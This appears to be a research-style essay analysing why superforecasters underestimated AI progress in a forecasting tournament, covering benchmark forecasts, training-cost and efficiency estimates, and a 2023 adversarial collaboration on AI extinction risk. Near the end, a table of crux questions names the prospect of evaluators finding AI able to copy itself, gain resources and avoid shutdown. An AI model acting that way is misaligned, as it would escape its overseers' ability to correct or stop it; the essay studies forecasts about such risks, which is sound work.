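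Specialists who answered a survey by AI Impacts in mid-2022 expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to answer simple factual questions better than an expert could. Cotra judges that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months of the survey.

Generalist forecasters with a strong interest in AI had not expected Minerva's result either. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Samotsvety used software that allowed any shape of forecast, whereas Hypermind limited how wide a range its users could enter. Eli Lifland, who had forecast on Hypermind, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the 2022 MMLU result without that limit. But he was 90% sure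 that Minerva's MATH score would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Some later forecasts were much closer. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, participants predicted the best scores on five benchmarks for 2025:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
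| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five, too high on one and clearly too low on the other two. These forecasters looked about a year ahead and the tournament's participants more than two years, so the comparison does not prove that people had become better at forecasting AI. OpenAI's o3 also raised the FrontierMath score to 24% during the survey, which made a score of 40% easier for anyone who answered afterwards to imagine.

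Experts on a later panel again greatly underestimated progress on at least one benchmark. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets, which change regularly.

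### Accuracy over all 38 questions

Despite their poor results on AI, the superforecasters were about as accurate over all 38 resolved questions as experts forecasting in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between ranking 50th and 43rd among 100 people. The Forecasting Research Institute did not find this gap statistically significant.

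The resolved questions also covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and both groups were too optimistic about the climate technologies. Only four of the 38 questions were about AI, so an average over all of them can easily hide a difference between the groups on AI.

Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. That score would rank about third from the bottom among 100 participants.

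Individual participants, though, did not beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which both methods predict well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change method, but they did not beat extending the trend.

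Neither method would have helped much in forecasting MATH scores in July 2022. Predicting no change would have given about 50% for 2024, far too low. Extending a straight line from 7% in January 2021 through 50% at the end of June 2022 would have given 100% by early 2024, which was too high. A month earlier, before Minerva, both methods would have given about 7%.

To learn whether people who forecast well over a few years also hold a particular view of the long-run risks, the institute divided participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' short-run accuracy therefore gives no reason to favor either the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction from AI or the AI experts' higher one.

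The accuracy scores combined all subjects, so a participant could rank near the top by forecasting energy and weapons well while missing badly on AI. Accuracy on AI alone could therefore be linked to views of AI risk even if these correlations don't show it. With only a few related AI questions resolved, it would also be hard to distinguish participants who understood AI better from those who expected more of every new technology.

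## Did the argument from failed predictions cause the underestimates?

The argument from failed predictions appears in the superforecasters' rationales, but that is not enough to show that it caused their underestimates. It may have lowered their forecasts, or they may have reached low forecasts for other reasons and used the argument to defend them. Anyone who expects slow AI progress has a reason to bring up past hype, whatever led them to expect it.

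The argument from failed predictions caused the underestimates only if superforecasters would have made noticeably higher forecasts for MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad had they given it no weight. Many of them must have believed the argument by October 2022 and let it affect their answers to those four questions, and their other reasons must have been too weak to produce the same forecasts alone. McCluskey's recollection that many superforecasters suspected hype is evidence that they believed the argument, but it doesn't show how that belief affected those forecasts.

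The argument also probably caused at most part of the superforecasters' underestimates, because the domain experts' estimates were too low as well. If unbiased forecasters would have averaged about 50% on the four outcomes, the superforecasters' 9.7% was about 40 points too low and the experts' 24.6% was about 25 points too low. Whatever misled the experts probably misled the superforecasters too. If it lowered both groups' estimates equally, causes specific to the superforecasters account for only about 15 points of their error.

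### The questions about test scores

Teams used the argument on the advanced AI question, the Bostrom question and the extinction question. Hadshar quotes no passages from the questions on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY or the Olympiad, so the quotations don't show whether any team cited past hype when forecasting test scores. On the MATH question, at least one participant drew the opposite lesson, taking Hypermind's low predictions as a warning not to underestimate AI.

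The difference may arise because the well-known failed predictions were about AGI rather than benchmarks. A forecaster who used failed predictions to argue against a high MATH score had to cite ones about a different subject.

Forecasters can reason from failed predictions without writing it down. Someone who had decided that AI was overhyped might have given a low forecast for the MATH benchmark and explained it by the difficulty of the problems. Even if we had every rationale and none mentioned hype, we still wouldn't know whether the argument from failed predictions caused the underestimates.

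According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters first discussed their forecasts in groups with other superforecasters. If recalling past hype in those groups had lowered their forecasts, the forecasts for MATH should have fallen during the discussions, but they rose substantially between July and October. The argument could still have kept the first forecasts low, if superforecasters already believed it when they joined, or made the later rise smaller than it should have been.

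### The cost of the largest training run

For Question 46, participants forecast how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The question is a useful comparison because the forecasts were low and many of the reasons for them are public.

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), another post written with the institute. The expert group included specialists in other risks, because only five to seven AI specialists answered this question and a related one on efficiency.

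Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had spent about $50 million on training GPT-4 in August 2022. If that is right, the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024 was already too low when they submitted it in October 2022. Epoch called its estimate a tentative guess, but a lower estimate of $43 million, by a researcher named Cottier, is also above the superforecasters' median.

The median forecast for 2030 was roughly $100 million, about twice the estimated cost of GPT-4. The question has not yet resolved, but past growth in costs makes the forecast look far too low. Epoch put the largest run of 2023 at $61 million and assumed that spending would grow by between 34% and 91% a year. At those rates, the projected cost would pass $100 million in 2024 or 2025 and reach between $470 million and $5.7 billion in 2030. The $100 million forecast would be right only if growth from 2023 onwards averaged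 about 7% a year.

Most of the recorded reasons for low forecasts were about flat costs, tight budgets, scarce data and better efficiency. Team 336 pointed to "serious belt-tightening" at Meta and Google, and thought GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Team 340 suggested that developers might train many separate parts and connect them, so that no single experiment would cost much even if total spending grew. It added that developers seemed to agree on keeping each run to a few months, which might limit spending on each.

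A forecaster could believe all of this without knowing of any failed predictions about AI. But two other passages come closer to the argument from failed predictions.

Team 340 wrote, "Maybe the recent spending spree was just researchers showing off", and suggested that companies would soon come to their senses. Hadshar lists this among the reasons for lower spending. The team was appealing to hype, but to explain why companies were spending money, and it did not mention any failed prediction. On the extinction question, the same team had written that AI experts and enthusiasts tended towards extreme optimism. Some of its members may therefore have been suspicious of enthusiasm about AI on both questions.

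Team 341 made a real argument from a failed projection. It calculated that, on a trend from AI Impacts, the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Even the low end of that range was more than 40 times GPT-3's cost. Unlike the teams that cited Kurzweil, team 341 gave both the projected figure and the result, so readers could see the size of the error.

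The team was right that this projection had failed, but it then concluded that costs had "flattened out". If Epoch's estimate is correct, OpenAI had by then spent about eleven times as much on GPT-4 as on GPT-3, so costs were still rising quickly even though the projection was 40 times too high.

Past failures had some influence on the written reasons for this question, mainly through one team's calculation, but they were a small part of the case for low spending. Even without the two passages that mention them, there were plenty of reasons to forecast $35 million.

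### Fast trends that forecasters expected to slow

The teams also expected training efficiency to grow slowly. Question 48 asked how much less computing developers would need to train a system to recognise pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, than they had needed for AlexNet, a system from 2012. By May 2019, the required computing had fallen by a factor of 44.

A factor of 44 over seven years is growth of about 72% a year. Team 340 calculated that growth at this rate would give a factor of 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030. Most forecasts were much lower. The table gives the yearly growth implied by the groups' low and high forecasts, which are the median participant's 5th and 95th percentiles.

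| | Earlier growth or Epoch's assumption | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of training | 72% (2012–2019) | 23–58% | 41–70% |
| Spending on the largest run | 34–91% (assumed by Epoch in 2023) | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |

Even the superforecasters' high forecasts for efficiency implied slower growth than the record available to them at the time. The forecasts looked worse still after a study published in December 2022 found that efficiency in computer vision had been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

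Team 337 argued that such rapid growth was hard to sustain and would "usually revert to the mean". An unusually good exam result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one because luck contributed to the first. Seven years of improvement are harder to attribute to luck, so a forecaster needs some reason to expect the sources of improvement to run out. Team 341 gave such a reason when it suggested that researchers might have lost interest in efficient training, since nobody seemed to have submitted anything to OpenAI's public leaderboard for it. Team 339 thought that base rates were little help and that further exponential growth was as plausible as stagnation.

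None of these reasons relies on a failed prediction. But low forecasts for spending and efficiency could delay the expected arrival of powerful AI by decades. Epoch's Direct Approach model estimates how much computing a transformative AI system would require, then uses growth in spending, hardware and efficiency to estimate when someone could train one. Hadshar replaced the model's spending and efficiency forecasts with the tournament's and left the rest unchanged.

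| Forecasts used in the model | Median arrival year | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own | 2036 | 76% |
| Experts' | 2052 | 65% |
| Superforecasters' | 2065 | 53% |

Using the superforecasters' figures moved the date from 2036 to 2065, close to their median of 2060 on the advanced AI question. A forecaster could therefore have reached a date around 2060 by expecting slow growth in budgets and efficiency, without considering Kurzweil's or Simon's predictions.

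The model does not account for everything the superforecasters believed. In the survey after the tournament, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with the model's 53% (another passage in Hadshar's post gives 35%). Part of the difference comes from the survey's demanding definition, which required a year of economic growth above 15%. Hadshar also thinks the forecasters would probably have rejected the model's assumptions. They may have thought AGI needed a new breakthrough, or distrusted anyone who offered an early date. The argument from failed predictions could explain more of their long-run forecasts than of their forecasts of test scores.

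### Hydrogen and carbon capture

If the superforecasters distrusted optimistic predictions about every new technology, their forecasts should also have been more cautious than the experts' outside AI. The tournament asked about two climate technologies. One question concerned the price of green hydrogen, which producers make with renewable electricity. Another concerned direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared the median forecasts with the results for 2024:

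| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on AI and on both other technologies. Their forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on the other two, where progress was disappointing, but less accurate on AI, which advanced quickly. This pattern fits a general tendency to discount new technology.

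But the size of the discount was badly wrong for both carbon capture and AI. The correct figure for carbon capture was 98% below the experts' forecast. The superforecasters' forecast was only 47% below the experts', and still 32 times too high. On AI, the superforecasters should have forecast higher than the experts, so no single discount would have worked for both.

The comparison also cannot show why the superforecasters were more cautious. They may have remembered other technologies that arrived late, or stayed closer to current prices and quantities, as they might have on a question about oil. They may also have doubted that companies could finance and build enough plants in two years, a problem that does not affect benchmark scores. Any of these would lead to a higher forecast for the hydrogen price and a lower one for carbon capture.

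The gap may also come more from the experts than from the superforecasters. People who spend their careers on carbon capture probably believe in it more than most, and the tournament had only nine climate experts. If those nine were unusually hopeful, the superforecasters would look sceptical by comparison even if they had applied no discount.

Hadshar observes that the superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts on most of the tournament's questions, and that the groups disagreed most about AI. The questions with lower estimates included the risks from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, where Kurzweil's mistakes are irrelevant. A reluctance to predict large changes of any kind would explain low estimates across these topics better than distrust of technology forecasts, though superforecasters could have had both.

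### Other reasons for the low forecasts

Some superforecasters probably had not heard of Minerva when they first forecast MATH scores. Their unfamiliarity with it explains less about their final forecasts, which were higher but still too low.

The forecasters could not have looked up everything that mattered. In October 2022 nobody outside OpenAI and its partners knew how much GPT-4 was costing, and Cottier's estimate appeared the following year. The published record of training costs looked fairly flat, and it would have misled any forecaster who trusted it, whatever they thought about AI's past.

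Participants also had little time for each question. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* puts the typical participant's effort at dozens of hours. Someone who spent 45 hours on 15 questions had three hours for each, including time to read other people's arguments and write their own.

The superforecasters did worse than the domain experts on all four AI outcomes, possibly because they had weaker technical knowledge. But McCluskey, in the account reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, says he knew as much about AI risk as any of the subject experts he interacted with. If those experts were typical, the domain experts' advantage may have come partly from a greater willingness to believe in fast progress. This would have helped them on any AI question where progress turned out to be fast, whether or not they understood the systems better.

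Published accounts of Steinhardt's separate forecasting contest disagree about how experts compared with the forecasters he hired. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that experts underpredicted progress even more than the hired forecasters did, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* ranks the hired forecasters last. The claim about the experts has little support. The sentence quoted as evidence is only about the forecasters, and Steinhardt was guessing when he described what his colleagues would have predicted in 2021. In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters both submitted forecasts before the results were known, and the experts did better.

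The superforecasters had earned their title in political forecasting, and habits from that work may also have contributed to the underestimates. On a question such as whether a government will fall within six months, a forecaster usually does well to start from a high probability of no change. But a benchmark record can only stay the same or improve, and any research group can break it. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of a large improvement in a given year, there would be a 64% chance of at least one. A forecaster who considered each group separately could see that each was unlikely to succeed and wrongly conclude that the record would stand.

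A habit of predicting little change fits more of the evidence than the argument from failed predictions does. It would lower forecasts for MATH, training costs and efficiency, and keep forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture nearer to present levels. A good forecaster might acquire this habit because, in the institute's results, predicting no change did well across the 38 resolved questions. But nobody has shown that the superforecasters reasoned this way about test scores. They also expected far more carbon capture than took place, so if they had the habit, they did not follow it everywhere.

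People who took AI very seriously made similar mistakes about MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the Hypermind forecasters, later called his MATH prediction "quite poor" in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*. He did not dismiss the surprise as hype, and said he would think about how it affected his views on AI risk.

Samotsvety, a clearer case, had also underestimated progress on MATH, yet by January 2023 it gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, about thirty times the superforecasters' median on the Bostrom question. The definitions differ, and Samotsvety may have become more confident about AGI after seeing Minerva and ChatGPT. Even so, general contempt for AI predictions is unlikely to have caused its low forecast for MATH, so forecasters could underestimate that benchmark without relying on the argument from failed predictions.

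### How to test the claim

The institute could learn much more from the individual comments and forecasts than anyone can from the team rationales. It could have two readers who can't see the forecasts mark every comment that appeals to failed predictions, and record who wrote it, when, and on which question. A researcher could then compare the benchmark forecasts of superforecasters who used the argument with those of superforecasters who did not.

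To test whether the argument lowered forecasts, a researcher would need to check how participants changed the forecasts they had first made alone. Comparing those who used the argument with those who didn't would not be enough, because people who already expected low scores would have been more likely to use it. Suppose two superforecasters both began at 40% for the best MATH score, and both learned about Minerva in August. If the one who had been arguing about past hype moved to 60% and the other to 75%, the argument may have kept the first forecast lower. A single pair could differ for many reasons, so the researcher would need to find the same pattern in other people with similar technical knowledge.

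Forecasts on other subjects would help to separate the explanations. If the people who used the argument gave lower forecasts for AI benchmarks but not for carbon capture, they probably distrusted AI predictions specifically. Lower forecasts for both would suggest that they distrusted predictions about technology in general. If they also gave lower chances of nuclear war, the most likely explanation would be that they were broadly reluctant to predict change, and that the argument was one way they expressed this reluctance.

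The tournament may have been too small to show whether superforecasters who used the argument made different forecasts from those who didn't. About 30 superforecasters answered each of the long-run AI questions. If a similar number answered a benchmark question and ten of them used the argument, the two groups' average forecasts would have to differ by slightly more than one standard deviation for a conventional significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test could miss a smaller but still important effect.

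A new, larger experiment could give a clearer answer. Researchers would randomly divide several hundred forecasters into three equal groups. One group would read a list of failed AI predictions, another would read about forecasts that had been too low, such as Hypermind's for MATH, and the third would read nothing about past forecasts. All three would then predict scores on current benchmarks. Because the groups were random, any large difference between their predictions would have to come from the reading. The forecasters would also predict a date for AGI, which would show whether reading about failed predictions changes long-run forecasts more than forecasts of benchmark scores.

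## Why did months of argument with domain experts not move superforecasters?

The organisers paid for persuasive arguments and gave participants four months to make them, yet few people changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was true even of the most active participants. The institute's working paper, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), reported minimal convergence, with the largest disagreement over AI. The later journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), likewise found that neither side had materially moved the other.

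The working paper left two questions for later research: why the experts' much higher estimates of extinction risk from AI had so little effect on the superforecasters, and why the superforecasters' lower estimates had so little effect on the experts. The argument from failed predictions can help answer only the first question, because a history of over-optimistic experts gives superforecasters a reason to distrust experts but doesn't explain why the experts distrusted them.

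### Movement within each group and between them

On the advanced AI question, the institute's figures show that the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of the experts' estimates grew by 35%. The superforecasters could agree more with one another without moving closer to the experts. For example, if three superforecasters started with 2040, 2060 and 2100 and finished with 2050, 2060 and 2080, the gap between their earliest and latest dates would halve, but their median would still be 2060. The final medians that Hadshar reports for the two groups were fourteen years apart.

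The experts' forecasts could have spread out because some experts accepted the case for later dates while others became surer of early ones. The spread could also have grown without anyone changing their mind. About half of the experts dropped out, and if those who left had favored dates near the middle, the remaining forecasts would be further apart. Only about two dozen experts answered the question, so one or two very late dates could also have widened the spread.

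The groups did come closer on the cost of the largest training run. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts for 2030 after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Published costs looked flat, which helped anyone arguing for a low number. Spending then grew so fast that even the experts' first forecasts now look too low, so the discussion probably made their forecasts less accurate.

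In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that superforecasters and experts often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. The median superforecaster expected AI to win its first gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. The AI experts' median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 12%, almost six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. Their median probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'.

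Karger et al. also concluded that the superforecasters' doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting another AI winter. The two groups' forecasts of benchmark scores in 2030 barely differed. If memories of past hype had been the main obstacle to agreement about risk, the superforecasters should have expected much lower scores than the experts. Those memories may have had more effect on forecasts of when AGI would arrive, where the superforecasters' median was much later than the experts'.

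### How past hype could block an argument

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, wrote that he never found a way to get colleagues who suspected hype to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. Their suspicion could have kept them from looking closely. Someone who thinks AI specialists are habitually over-optimistic will discount their dates, and can also discount their reasons, because the specialists of the 1960s also had reasons that many intelligent people found convincing.

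Suppose two listeners both give a 20% chance of AGI by 2050, and then hear an impressive case for it from an expert. The first thinks experts would produce a case this good 95% of the time if AGI were coming by 2050, and 30% of the time if it were not. Her estimate should rise to 44%. The second agrees on the 95%, but he remembers past hype and thinks experts nearly always have an impressive case, so he uses 85% instead of 30%. His estimate should rise only to 22%, even though he has found no flaw in the argument. A second argument of the same kind will not change it much either, because he expected that one too.

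He also has little reason to spend an evening checking the details. If he expects to hear a good-sounding case whether or not AGI is near, he can expect to learn little from studying it closely, and he has other questions to answer. He would then keep discounting the case, since he would seldom look at the material that might show him this one was different.

None of this applies to a result that the listener can check without trusting the expert, such as a score on MATH. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts substantially between July and October. They may have accepted the published results but rejected what the experts inferred from them. McCluskey similarly suspected that much of the disagreement was about whether rising scores were a sign of more general intelligence or came from tuning systems for narrow tasks.

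McCluskey's one clear success involved a specific objection. A fellow participant thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality, so McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect. The participant came to think that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey guessed that the man had similar objections he never got around to describing. A general suspicion of hype is harder to answer by recommending a book, because it rests on past events, such as the AI hype of the 1960s.

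The sceptics remembered technologies, such as the internet, that had done less for economic growth than people predicted, and McCluskey conceded that such cases create a presumption against whoever forecasts the largest effects. He also understood why someone who followed AI through headlines would see 75 years of steady overstatement, with success always about thirty years away. He wrote that industries rarely switch quickly from overstating their progress to understating it, but he believed AI had done so.

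He lacked evidence he could show other people. His impression was that the most general AI systems had gone from matching less than 1% of human cognition a decade earlier to about 10% in 2022, but he tried and failed to turn this into a measurement. Whatever a superforecaster thought about the history of AI, it was reasonable not to change a forecast because of that impression.

### Thin engagement and missing specialists

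Superforecasters may have kept their views because nobody gave them a good enough argument for changing them. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the effort to persuade too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disputes, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its goals were not aligned with ours, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. Damien Laird, who published a post-mortem of the tournament, recalled that team members posted fewer comments and chat messages as the months went on.

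The tournament may also have had the wrong experts. McCluskey noticed no machine-learning specialists, and thought the experts he met would probably beat random guessing in their fields, but perhaps not by much. A participant who disagreed with him about AI, but like him found the debate shallow, complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with serious criticism of their views.

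McCluskey also blamed himself. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten "the existence of smart people who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype", and he arrived unprepared to explain why he disagreed. Others may have made the same mistake, since Karger and colleagues report in the journal article that strong proponents of AI risk expected other participants to give higher long-range AI risk forecasts than they did. People who think their audience already half agrees with them are likely to leave out the argument it needs to hear.

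If this explanation were right, the people who engaged most should have changed their forecasts most, yet the most active participants hardly changed theirs either. But someone could be active on dozens of questions without ever having a long conversation about AI. Separating the effect of long conversations from that of general activity required a different study, with more hours on a single subject and better-informed opponents.

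### Deference and rewards

Superforecasters held their first group discussions among themselves. Each knew the others had a record of accuracy, but had no comparable record by which to judge the experts who arrived later. If twenty colleagues with good records favour a date around 2060 and a newcomer says 2035, moving towards the colleagues is sensible by the standard of forecasting accuracy that earned superforecasters their title.

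If superforecasters deferred to one another, the spread of their dates would narrow without shifting towards the experts' dates. But sharing evidence within the group would narrow it too. Deference also doesn't explain why their colleagues favoured a late date in the first place. If enough of them began by suspecting hype, the others could have adopted the late date without considering the argument from past hype.

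Reciprocal scoring paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts, which gave them a reason to learn what their peers believed but did not require them to agree. Seeing so many low forecasts may still have moved participants' estimates closer to them, but the experts saw the same forecasts and kept their higher estimates.

### The experts' refusal and different starting points

Experts could also discount superforecasters' low estimates because superforecasters were generalists, most of them without technical training, whose record came from questions about elections and wars. Superforecasters who remembered past hype could discount experts' early dates in a similar way. Since neither side would move, an explanation that applies to both has an advantage over one that applies only to superforecasters.

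Karger and colleagues argue that the result is less puzzling if the participants were ordinary people with limited time and attention, who looked for evidence that confirmed what they thought once the threat of embarrassment receded, than if they were ideal reasoners sifting faint clues about the distant future. Forecasters who are wrong about 2100 probably won't have to face their colleagues, as they would if they were wrong about next year. As support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones.

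That finding could also reflect sincere belief, since someone who thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses people will forecast little harm in the next few years and a great deal later on. It also concerns the people who feared AI most, so it is weaker evidence of how sceptical superforecasters reasoned. If the sceptics were looking for confirmation, though, they could have found plenty in AI's history, and they would have cited past hype to support a view they already held.

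Even ideal reasoners can remain far apart after seeing the same evidence if they start far apart. Suppose one person gives a 0.1% chance of a disaster and another gives 25%, and both see evidence that doubles the odds. The first should move to 0.2% and the second to 40%. Both responded to the evidence in the same way, yet the gap between them grew from about 25 percentage points to about 40. A small change in a very low forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster is stubborn.

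The starting points seem to have had little to do with AI in particular. In his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger said that people who gave a high estimate for one of the tournament's risks tended to give high estimates for others. He suggested that participants might differ over how fragile or resilient the world is.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The institute ran a follow-up study in April and May 2023 to find out why the disagreement about AI had persisted. The study used adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents, often with a neutral moderator, have to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds.

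Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. In the tournament, they had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for good rationales or a cooperative manner. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and expected each to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Including them directly addressed the complaint that superforecasters had never met people who could argue well for concern about AI.

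The sceptics and the concerned participants argued for eight weeks on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might settle their disagreement. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls. The organisers asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most sceptics attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In the tournament, participants had a few dozen hours to cover all the topics, which ranged from plague to carbon capture.

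Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues give these results:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics' mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group's mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

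The two groups' medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell, away from the concerned group. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

Argument caused little of even this movement. Three of the six concerned participants who changed their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to react. A fourth had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and a fifth gave no explanation. The sixth cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, the only stated reason that looks like persuasion.

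At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Each group's account of the other's case largely matched what the other group had written. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement persisted because the groups engaged too little or misunderstood each other. Karger went further, telling Rodriguez that he thought this explanation could be rejected and that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

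The study weakens McCluskey's explanation but does not rule it out. A person can list an opponent's arguments accurately without appreciating how strong they are. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them or had its facts wrong, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. The organisers had also chosen people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than a typical superforecaster whose forecast was closer to the middle.

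### Past patterns and the burden of proof

Past hype featured less in these arguments than in the 2022 team rationales. In the survey, one sceptic, identified in the study as James, wrote that AGI was "much harder than experts think, and will take longer". Another, Blake, compared the concerned group's scenarios to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. As a warning of disaster, Y2K belongs to a different reference class from Kurzweil's predictions of progress.

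Stella, a concerned participant asked to state the sceptics' case, described a third class, arguments that depend on long lines of reasoning with no direct evidence. She wrote that the arguments that AI would end humanity were of this type, and that such arguments "are often wrong". This is the same kind of discount as in 2022, but applied to a style of argument rather than to a field or its enthusiasts.

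Several sceptics also knew that recent forecasts of AI had been too low. When Eve listed the concerned group's best points, she included that AI had developed "far faster than most even relatively recent forecasts suggested", and Hank and James made similar entries. They were stating the other side's case, so they may not have given the point much weight themselves. But they thought it one of the better arguments against them, and the sceptics' median still rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

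The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%, so doubt about whether such AI would arrive cannot explain the remaining gap. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

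Memories of disappointing technology could still have influenced sceptics who accepted that AI would match people. They may have expected AI's effects to spread slowly, as McCluskey's colleagues thought the internet's had. The median sceptic gave a 2% chance that AI would bring a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070, compared with 43% in the concerned group. The low figure could reflect a belief that growth forecasts for new technology are usually exaggerated, or simply a look at past growth rates.

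In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute attributes much of the disagreement to broader differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to reason that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity is unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals, such as the large mammals of most continents, after a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups argued from past patterns, but neither argument depends on earlier predictions having failed.

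The choice of pattern also determined which side had the burden of proof. Sceptics pointed out that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. Yael, in the concerned group, thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Multiplying a string of probabilities gives a small number, so each side could make the other's outcome look unlikely by treating it as the one that needed explaining. The sceptics also doubted that theories with several logical steps were much use in forecasting, so answering their objections with more theory meant offering the kind of evidence they trusted least.

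### What would have moved them

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions whose answers might change minds. The organisers selected 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and a few more for longer study. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. The table gives the medians for five of the questions.

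| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Sceptics' chance of it | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Concerned group's chance of it | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their view of AI risk | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their view of it | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
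| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| A year of growth above 15%, by 2070 | 2% | 0.5% | 43% | 26% |

The sceptics gave AI twice the chance of success in mathematics that the concerned group did, but they thought such success would leave the risk almost unchanged. They did not see better test results as evidence of danger, so an expert who proved that AI was advancing faster than they believed would have changed their timelines but hardly affected their forecast of catastrophe.

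A demonstration of dangerous behaviour would have moved the sceptics much more than argument did. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate would rise about tenfold, to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as rarely persuaded by theory but willing to respond to a real case that confirmed it. Since they thought such a finding very unlikely by 2030, they did not expect to change their minds.

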